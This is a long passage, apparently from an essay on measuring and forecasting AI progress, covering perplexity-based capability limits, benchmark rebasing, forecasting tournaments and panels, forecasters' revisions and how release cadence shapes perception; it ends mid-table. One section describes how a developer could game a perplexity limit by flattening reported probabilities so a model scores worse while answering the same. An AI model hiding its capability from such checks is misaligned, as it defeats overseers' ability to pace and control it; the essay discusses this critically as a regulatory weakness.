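Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A model that gives one right token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4 over those two tokens.

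The measure matters now because OpenAI has proposed using it to regulate the pace of AI. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only when they can show adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the suggested measure is perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

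Evaluators can score models on how well they predict text without writing an answer key or hiring judges. New text appears every day, so they can use text that no model has seen in training. Scores have no obvious ceiling near the current frontier, although there must be one, because some text, such as the reported result of a coin toss, can't be reliably predicted.

Comparisons of perplexity between companies' models need some care, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models find the same passage equally predictable, at 400 bits of information. If the first splits it into 200 tokens and the second into 250, the first averages 2 bits per token, for a perplexity of 4, and the second averages 1.6, for a perplexity of about 3. Measuring bits per character instead removes the difference.

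Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the measure, but argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable. The main reason is probably reinforcement learning, in which companies train a model on tasks after training it to predict text. This second stage can make a model far better at long software projects without making it any better at predicting the next word. Kaplan expects that a limit on perplexity would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, so models would keep getting more capable while their perplexity stayed the same.

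He also thinks the measure is easy to game. Under a limit, companies would want a bad score, which is much easier to produce than the good score they want on an ordinary benchmark. For example, a company could flatten the probabilities that its model reports. This would worsen the model's perplexity without changing which token it ranks as most likely, so most of its answers would stay the same.

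The proposal might still work if outside evaluators had direct access to each model straight after the first stage of training, before anyone could adjust it. They would then measure one ingredient of capability quite accurately. Time horizons come much closer to what a limit on capability is meant to control, but METR needs weeks to measure one, and the tasks in its suite were already too short for the best models in May.

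## Comparing progress with what experts forecast

Time horizons, prices and index points show how far the frontier has moved, but not whether it moved further than people expected. Testing that fairly requires forecasts written down beforehand, because after a launch people can easily believe they saw it coming. Since 2022, researchers have collected forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Most of the errors on AI benchmarks have been underestimates of progress.

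### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast needs to include the date it was made, because the best score can change while a survey is still open. When the website AI Digest began collecting forecasts for 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55%. OpenAI then announced o3, which scored 71.7%, and the organizers updated their reference figures several weeks after opening the survey, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the results. Two people who expected the same pace of progress could therefore have started from figures about 17 points apart.

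Comparing progress with a forecast requires specifying which version of the test counts and who runs it. OpenAI's own evaluation put o3 at about 25% on FrontierMath, while the model's best score in Epoch's runs was 18.7%.

The hardest part is the resolution rule, which sets out how the organizers will decide the outcome, because publishers often change a test between the forecast and the deadline. The maintainers of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth depend on live web pages, which can also change. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, so AI Digest's question about whether that risk would rise could not be settled.

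Rebasing alone can create a surprise. Suppose that in late 2025 someone forecast a time horizon of six hours for a coming model, and METR then measured eight hours with its new tasks. The new tasks and a later correction raised GPT-5's horizon by 48%. If they raised the new model's horizon by the same factor, the old tasks would have given 5.4 hours, slightly below the forecast. To work after rebasing, a rule for scoring forecasts needs to specify the version in use on the forecast date and how the organizers will convert scores if the publisher replaces that version, preferably using several models scored on both.

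Many forecasters give a range as well as a median, and a good score takes account of both. One standard method, the quantile score, penalizes each percentile separately. For the percentile τ (written as a fraction), a forecast x and an outcome y:

- penalty = τ × (y − x) if the outcome is above the forecast
- penalty = (1 − τ) × (x − y) if the outcome is below it

An outcome above a forecaster's 80th percentile is therefore penalized four times as much per unit as one below it, so forecasters do best by stating the percentiles they believe. Suppose two forecasters both give a median time horizon of eight hours. Forecaster A's 20th and 80th percentiles are 4 and 16 hours, and forecaster B's are 2 and 32. The table shows the sum of each forecaster's three penalties, measured in doublings, where lower is better.

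| Actual time horizon | Forecaster A (4 to 16 hours) | Forecaster B (2 to 32 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 16 hours | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 32 hours | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 64 hours | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Comparing only their medians would give the two people the same score every time. Under the quantile score, A's more confident forecast does better when their shared median is nearly right, and B's more cautious forecast does better when it is far off.

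People have confused the most likely date in one famous forecast with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can easily differ. For example, someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years has a most likely year of 2027 but a median of 2030.

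### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and biological risk. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what AI systems achieved.

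| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

About one in ten of the outcomes that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen, and here all four did. But the same improvements in language models drove all four, so the result is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

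The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical forecaster was no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical forecaster, but still no more accurate than extending the trend. When people call a new model surprising, it is useful to check whether its results also differ much from what the trend predicted.

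The same check applies to AI systems that make forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and do so more completely than almost anyone thought possible a year earlier. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) is more skeptical about a test on which the institute found that AI had reached parity. The test shows forecasters a prediction market's current price for some questions. Among forecasters with enough settled questions of this kind, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it.

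### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's survey had 421 respondents, mostly readers of its newsletter and social media posts. Five of the survey's questions covered benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the error in log-odds, where a positive number means progress was faster than the median forecast.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Error in log-odds |
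|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, by 20 points. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and suggested two causes. Some respondents relied on a sense that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores, since these would invite scrutiny.

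The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, which in log-odds is about as large an error as the 13-point miss on OSWorld. Flaws in the test may explain the error. OpenAI's later audit implies that the highest legitimate score is about 84%, and in Epoch's runs all the models together had solved only 87% of the tasks. The forecast score of 88% was therefore probably unattainable, however good the models became.

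The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact because two groups' errors canceled out. The median among people who answered before o3's announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before o3 and 275 afterwards. A different mix of early and late answers would have moved the median. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, helped create the survey.

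Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. These contained the outcome 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The average of 81% is very close to the target of 80%, but it is weak evidence of good calibration. Well over a hundred people gave a range on each benchmark, but each benchmark had only one outcome, so the ranges were tested against just five outcomes.

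Forecasters predicted benchmark results much more accurately than revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges included it. The starting figure supplied with the question was partly out of date, but Epoch calculates that correcting it would have raised the forecast to no more than about $19 billion.

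These forecasters are not typical of experts or the public. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were about as accurate in forecasting benchmark results one year ahead as those who expected this later. Staff of the AI Futures Project, who expect fast progress, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st of 413, and their worst errors were overestimates of progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

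### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since summer 2025 it has regularly surveyed AI researchers, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A panel median hides both. If half the experts are sure of a slow pace and half are sure of a fast one, the median can fall on a pace that nobody expects.

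In Wave 4 of the survey, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, before 2026 began, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

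However, a reader commented on the article that this score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. The standard error of a 33% score on 15 problems is about 12 percentage points, so the size of the jump is very uncertain. The benchmark's problems change over time, but the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if this score was partly luck and later sets prove harder.

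#### Wave 8, April to May 2026

Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included two questions about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest horizon measured by then was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians in the first two rows, and the third row follows from the first.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
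|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which an eight-hour horizon is as likely as not | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Doubling time implied for the rest of 2026 | 7.1 months | 6.9 months | 8.4 months |

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians.

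The forecasts for 2026 almost exactly matched METR's old trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. But METR had already estimated that horizons had been doubling every 3.6 months since 2024. If 80% horizons grow as fast as the 50% horizons used for that estimate, they would rise from 1.5 hours in April to about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. Most of the gap between the forecasts and the newer trend therefore existed before the Mythos measurement.

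The experts' two medians also imply an odd slowdown. Rising from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months takes 1.2 doublings, and reaching eight hours takes another 1.2. If that second rise took until the end of 2030, each doubling would take more than three years. Some panelists may have doubted that METR could measure an eight-hour horizon, since its task suite was running out of long tasks, but a sudden slowdown in the models themselves would be hard to reconcile with the trend.

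Timing also complicates this test, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7, almost two weeks before the survey opened. Panelists were partly forecasting METR's measurement of an existing model, and those who answered in the last few days could have looked it up. The institute will settle the question at the end of December, and the final figure is likely to be much higher. The ECI frontier has gained about ten points since June. If five points still correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, as they did at the ECI's launch, the 80% horizon would now be above ten hours. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that models may already have passed the level the median expert expected by 2030.

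The institute also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The answers use a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), and level 9 is a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture).

| Mean expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
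|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about halfway towards the experts, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Individual forecasts changed more than these averages suggest. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

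Experts and superforecasters were also more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% predicted a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. But about two-thirds of both experts and the public expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

The panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't be checked soon. In Wave 8, the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

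When a later vote of the panel will settle a question, forecasters have to predict other people's judgment, which may differ from their own. The Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed the answers to an early LEAP question of this kind, and corrected its report after a critic who writes as titotal explained the mistake, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

#### Later waves

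Wave 9 of the survey, from May 19 to June 10, covered risks. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) does not count this as such a restriction, because both models had already been released. Someone who expected governments to step in soon was broadly right, but would get no credit under this rule.

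Wave 10, from June 16 to July 7, covered benefits such as longer lives and faster economic growth. Most of its questions asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. An evaluator has to decide which scenario happened and can then score only the forecasts for that one. The highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* include no new time-horizon forecast, so they don't show whether the panel changed its mind after the Mythos result.

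### Forecasters who changed their minds

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts. Todd's own forecasts, published in March 2025, were also too slow.

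Some forecasters publish a revision every few months, which makes it possible to see what changed their minds.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, August 2025 | Chance that AI fully automates AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Ajeya Cotra, March 2026 | 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Over 100 hours |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median date for an "Automated Coder" | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
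| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Median date for an "Automated Coder" | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, April 2026 | Chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 | 15% | Just under 30% |

Cotra made her first forecast on January 14, when the longest horizon was about five hours. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative, mainly because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours at least once.

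Her original median implied a doubling every five months, and the revised figure implies a doubling in under three months. Extending METR's trend since 2024 from five hours would have given about 46 hours by the end of the year, above her 80th percentile. Much of her error therefore came from giving too much weight to the older, slower trend. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks, and almost all of her original range lay above that, so it may never be possible to score her forecast precisely.

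The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April revisions. New models, including Opus 4.6, had done well, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had switched to METR's new task suite and reanalyzed the older data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. They attributed this partly to the new suite's faster trend, so some of their revision reflects a change in how progress was measured.

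In August their forecasts barely moved, although they had added two methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. The AI Futures Project also compared events with *AI 2027* again and judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, compared with about 65% in April. But the group had dropped some older predictions between the two comparisons, so the figures are based on different sets of predictions.

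The year's largest forecast revision followed an estimate from METR rather than a model release. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that this would put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace its entire human research staff. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, and their conclusion depends heavily on one uncertain estimate.

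Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is a counterexample because he first revised his forecast towards slower progress. At the start of 2025 he thought it quite possible that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by about August. GPT-5 reached two hours 17 minutes. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024. That pace was still well short of his fast scenario.

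Eight months later he reversed this revision. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) cites several models in a row that exceeded his expectations and some very large software projects that AI had largely completed by itself. He had also expected models' 50% time horizons to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's suite, but the ratio now looked more like 20.

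Greenblatt's probability fell from 25% to 15% and then rose to almost 30%. This is consistent with good forecasting, because evidence can point either way. Repeated revisions in the same direction are a warning sign. If someone expects next year's probability to be higher than today's, today's should already be higher. The title of Cotra's article, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, refers to this kind of error.

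### Large releases, small releases and changed tests

The clearest large surprise in these records is o3. In December 2024 it raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%, about six weeks after the benchmark came out. The forecaster Peter Wildeford said its results far exceeded what people had anticipated. Forecasts submitted to AI Digest's survey before the announcement were too low, and those submitted just after it were slightly too high. Forecasters can therefore err by not expecting a big release or, after one, by expecting the next to be just as big.

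Small errors are harder to notice. Suppose each of 12 releases in a year raises the ECI frontier by half a point more than forecasters expected. Half a point is far less than the uncertainty in any single score, so no launch would look surprising. By the end of the year the forecast would be six points too low, which is about five months of progress at 14 points a year. Greenblatt's second revision followed this pattern. He wrote that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex would not have changed his mind much by themselves, and that it mattered that the next models also exceeded his expectations.

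The dates of published revisions make forecast errors look more clustered than they are, because forecasters tend to write after a launch. Greenblatt titled his August 2025 article after GPT-5, but he explained in a reply to a comment that he had mainly used the launch as an occasion to write up what he had learned during the year.

A surprise can also come from the test or its rebasing. Of the benchmark forecasts that missed, the one for Cybench is the best candidate for a real surprise about the models, because the gap was large and the respondents' stated reasons concerned the models and the companies. Faulty tasks probably caused much of the overshoot on SWE-bench Verified, and a set of 15 problems partly explains the size of the jump on LiveCodeBench Pro.

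Time horizons show how the causes combine. In August 2025 Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled about every four and a half months (135 days) so far that year. By April 2026 he put the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months. Strong models released late in the year, such as Opus 4.5, explain part of the change, and METR's new tasks probably explain some of the rest. He therefore based his August forecast on progress that looked slower then than it does now.

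Separating these causes would take repeated forecasts from the same people on the same measure. LEAP has a suitable panel, but its subject changes from wave to wave, and the Wave 8 time-horizon question has only one set of answers. A better survey would ask the panel every month to forecast the frontier's score 12 months ahead, on one dated edition of one index. If the errors grew steadily, forecasters would have misjudged the pace of progress. If the errors jumped when a new kind of model arrived, forecasters would have missed a breakthrough. If they jumped on the day a new edition came out, the cause would be the rebasing of the index.

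## Do frequent releases distort perception?

Researchers can check numerical forecasts against the outcome because forecasters write them down, which most people never do. Most people judge the pace of AI by the models they use, the news they read and the names companies give to new versions, so the release schedule itself might mislead them.

### Errors that depend on the release schedule

Here, distortion means the part of a person's error about the pace of progress that would disappear if the same progress came in fewer, larger releases. Suppose the frontier gains 14 ECI points in a year. A user who sees twelve monthly releases estimates a gain of 5 points, an error of 9. If the same progress had come in a single release, she would have estimated 10, an error of 4. The distortion is 5 points, and the other 4 points of error have some other cause.

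The same definition covers exaggeration. If someone would guess 20 after twelve launches but 15 after one, the errors are 6 and 1, and the distortion is again 5. Distortion is negative if frequent releases make people's estimates more accurate.

Two other causes of error look similar to the effect of frequent releases. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 will underestimate progress on almost any release schedule because he hasn't looked since. And an accountant may know every benchmark score and still think AI has hardly improved, because she judges it by whether it can close the books without her, and it still can't.

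### The reaction to GPT-5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 24 ECI points above GPT-4 and three above o3. New Scientist reported that its modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

Newport gave the fullest version of the disappointed reading in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, an article for The New Yorker. He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because companies scaled up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. OpenAI then built a larger model, code-named Orion, which improved on its predecessors by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The industry turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model for particular tasks. Newport compared this to souping up a car instead of building a better one.

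He accepted that GPT-5 wrote better code, but thought the gains were narrow, like those of a software update. OpenAI had announced it with more than two dozen charts, while GPT-4's leap, he thought, had been obvious without any. He also doubted what the charts showed, citing Apple researchers who found that reasoning models' performance collapsed on puzzles beyond a modest level of complexity. He thought AI tools might make only steady, gradual advances over the next few years.

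Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete that critics judged the two models by different standards, comparing GPT-4 with technology from before the generative AI industry existed and GPT-5 with rivals a few months old. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023 solved 2.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 65%. He thought GPT-4 would have been "dead on arrival" if it had come out in August 2025.

Nathan Lambert took a middle position in Interconnects. He thought GPT-5 had been promised as two incompatible things, a step towards superintelligence and a product cheap enough for hundreds of millions of people. He saw many small steps adding up to a big change, and no clear barrier to further progress. But he expected benchmark scores to improve a little more slowly from then on, and thought GPT-5 badly weakened the case for an exponential takeoff in ability.

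Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, agreed that GPT-5 was a small step from o3 and that OpenAI had overhyped it. He attributed the strength of the reaction to a combination of unrelated causes, only some of which depend on how often companies release models.

| Cause of disappointment | Would one large release have removed it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had already delivered most of the gain | Yes |
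| Rivals had released strong models weeks earlier | Only if they had also released less often |
| The name GPT-5 promised a leap | Mostly, since a 24-point step would have suited the name |
| A faulty router, usage caps and the sudden loss of older models | No |
| Doubt that benchmarks measure usefulness | No |

The disappointment was also uneven. Lambert expected people discussing the launch on Twitter to be let down and nearly all ChatGPT users to be happy. Wildeford likewise found that experts were unimpressed, while everyday users got a faster and more reliable product. According to Newport's summary on his site, more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so that is roughly one signature for every 175,000 users. Mowshowitz notes that use of OpenAI's models rose after the launch.

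We would expect this pattern if small steps hide progress, because people who had tried every model since GPT-4 had the least left to discover. But it would also appear if experts needed different things from the model, so it is only weak evidence of distortion.

People who had written down a forecast were less easily swayed by the mood. Wildeford had predicted a METR time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. He kept his median date for AGI at 2033, though he thought the result ruled out a very rapid takeoff from reinforcement learning. He also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $32 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, and they reached $30.4 billion.

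Newport's account of the pace of AI progress has held up badly, because the ECI frontier has risen faster since GPT-5 than it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. His doubt that benchmark gains carry over to everyday work has held up better, since no model has yet met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

The reaction soon reached Washington. Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Lovely lists policy decisions among the consequences, including permission for Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. Mowshowitz shared the worry but disagreed that the reaction caused these decisions, because officials had been pursuing market share for months and GPT-5 only gave them a new talking point.

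### How small steps could hide progress

The simplest mechanism is that a gain can be too small to notice. Suppose a user's tasks behave like WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark on which scores rise slowly with ECI, and her current model completes half of them. A typical two-month gain of 2.3 ECI points raises her success rate to 54.6%, and a two-year gain of 28 points raises it to 90%. To distinguish the gain from luck at the usual 95% threshold, she would need to try about 900 tasks on each model after two months, but only eight after two years.

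Most users try a new model on a handful of tasks, so they would report no difference after each of twelve releases but an obvious difference if the same improvements came in a single release. They could still notice the total improvement by remembering how the original model performed.

A user whose only reference is last month's model will see a small step every time. People often can't go back to earlier models to compare. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it shut down its older models without warning, though it soon reversed that decision. Peter Gostev, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went back to GPT-4's June 2023 version and struggled to find any interesting task it could do.

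Names can make the problem worse. John Licato, a computer scientist quoted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, thought GPT-5 was better but would disappoint people because of its "big version number", and that GPT-4.2 would have been a fairer name. Wildeford would have given the name GPT-5 to o1, the first reasoning model. Newport said on NPR that GPT-5 was not the transformative technology promised since GPT-4, according to Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR's All Things Considered*.

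Institutions can make the same mistake as users. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it tested whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. It concluded that they might add marginally to what existing open models could do, without substantially advancing the frontier. Lovely objects that a series of marginal increases can eventually produce a model that guides someone all the way to a pandemic, and weights can't be recalled once released. If a rule allows any release within two points of the previous one, twelve releases can add 24 points without breaking it. Comparing each release to a fixed reference point, such as what a person could do with a search engine alone, would prevent this.

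### How launches could exaggerate progress

Companies choose which results to announce, and with enough tests some result is likely to be a record. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as ten rivals, and its maker reports 25 benchmarks with independent errors. The model has a 1 in 11 chance of coming first on any one benchmark, so it has about a 91% chance of setting at least one record. Someone who follows the headlines would see a new record at nearly every launch, even if models did not improve.

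Real records can also mislead. Lawfare published a commentary on o3 after its December 2024 announcement, when the model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI. The best scores had taken four years to climb from 0% to 5%. The later jump looks much larger, but ARC-AGI scores follow a steep S-shaped curve as capability rises. With Epoch AI's estimate of the slope, going from 5% to 87.5% takes about 23 ECI points, and going from 0.1% to 5% takes about 19. The four years of slow gains could therefore have contained nearly as much progress as the months of rapid gains that followed.

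A cheap or well-timed model can also distort perception. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and many people concluded that China had caught up. Mowshowitz considers it a good but ordinary model, well behind the frontier. He attributes the panic to a misleading story about its cost, an app that showed the model's reasoning, and good timing.

Opinion on AI progress swung between extremes within a year. In November 2024, Reuters and TechCrunch reported doubts about whether larger models still brought large improvements. The Lawfare commentary said in December that this narrative had been overturned, the DeepSeek panic followed in January, and by August AI had supposedly hit a wall. Over the same nine months, the ECI frontier rose from about 137 to 150.

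The release of GPT-4 soon after ChatGPT may have created the most influential exaggeration of the pace of AI progress. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 followed about three and a half months later. METR originally estimated the time horizon of GPT-3.5 at 36 seconds and that of GPT-4 at five minutes, an eightfold gain. Someone who started with ChatGPT therefore saw a doubling about every five weeks, compared with every seven months in the long-run trend.

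That gain had built up over a longer period, because OpenAI already had a far more capable model when it launched ChatGPT. Lovely argues that these two launches set the public's expectations unrealistically high. If so, part of the later disappointment came from comparing normal progress with a pace that had never existed, and a large release caused the distortion rather than small ones.

### Small steps as the normal form of progress

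Another view is that releases are small because each advance is small. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Licato describes science as a series of minor changes that somebody eventually calls a major release. OpenAI's history gives this view some support. The company wanted Orion to be a big leap, but it fell short, and Wildeford repeats a rumor that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 for the name GPT-5 and rejected each one. If OpenAI had been deliberately holding back improvements to release them gradually, it would have had a bigger advance ready to release.

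However, not all the steps are small, since o1 alone added six ECI points, and release dates also depend on competition. Even if every release is small for good technical reasons, people can still misjudge the total progress. The reason releases are small matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because the only way to deliver the same progress in bigger steps would be to hold back finished models.

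In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, try the systems themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. The company also wanted to learn from weaker systems rather than have only one chance to get a dangerous one right. It said it might change its plans significantly if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

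In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when systems would suddenly go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the best way to prepare was to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution, and OpenAI says this is why it initially held back GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

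According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history, arguing that the company was already following the gradual approach when it released GPT-2 in stages.

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* raises the more basic objection that the argument for a gradual transition does not support research at full speed. Dividing a year's progress into twelve releases does not slow it down, but people get the improvements sooner, with about half the year's gain reaching them by midyear instead of at the end.

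Gradual release can teach a company how criminals misuse a model even if the public has no idea how fast models are improving. But regulation usually depends on someone noticing that the total change is large. Lovely thinks that ChatGPT and GPT-4 alerted the world, and that the public and the media now dismiss each small improvement as nothing. If he is right, gradual release helps engineers but doesn't show governments how much AI has improved.

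### Evidence from psychology

The study closest to this question, Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, is nearly fifty years old. It gave 128 psychology students at Leiden sets of growing numbers and 20 seconds per set to estimate what value the series would reach if it continued for as long again. Every student saw the same growth curves, but some saw three points on each curve and others saw five or seven.

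The students who saw seven points gave forecasts about a third as high as those from students who saw three. The typical answers below come from the straight lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to their results, applied to one of the curves.

| Points shown | Numbers the students saw | Typical answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 20, 148 | about 780 | about 8,100 |
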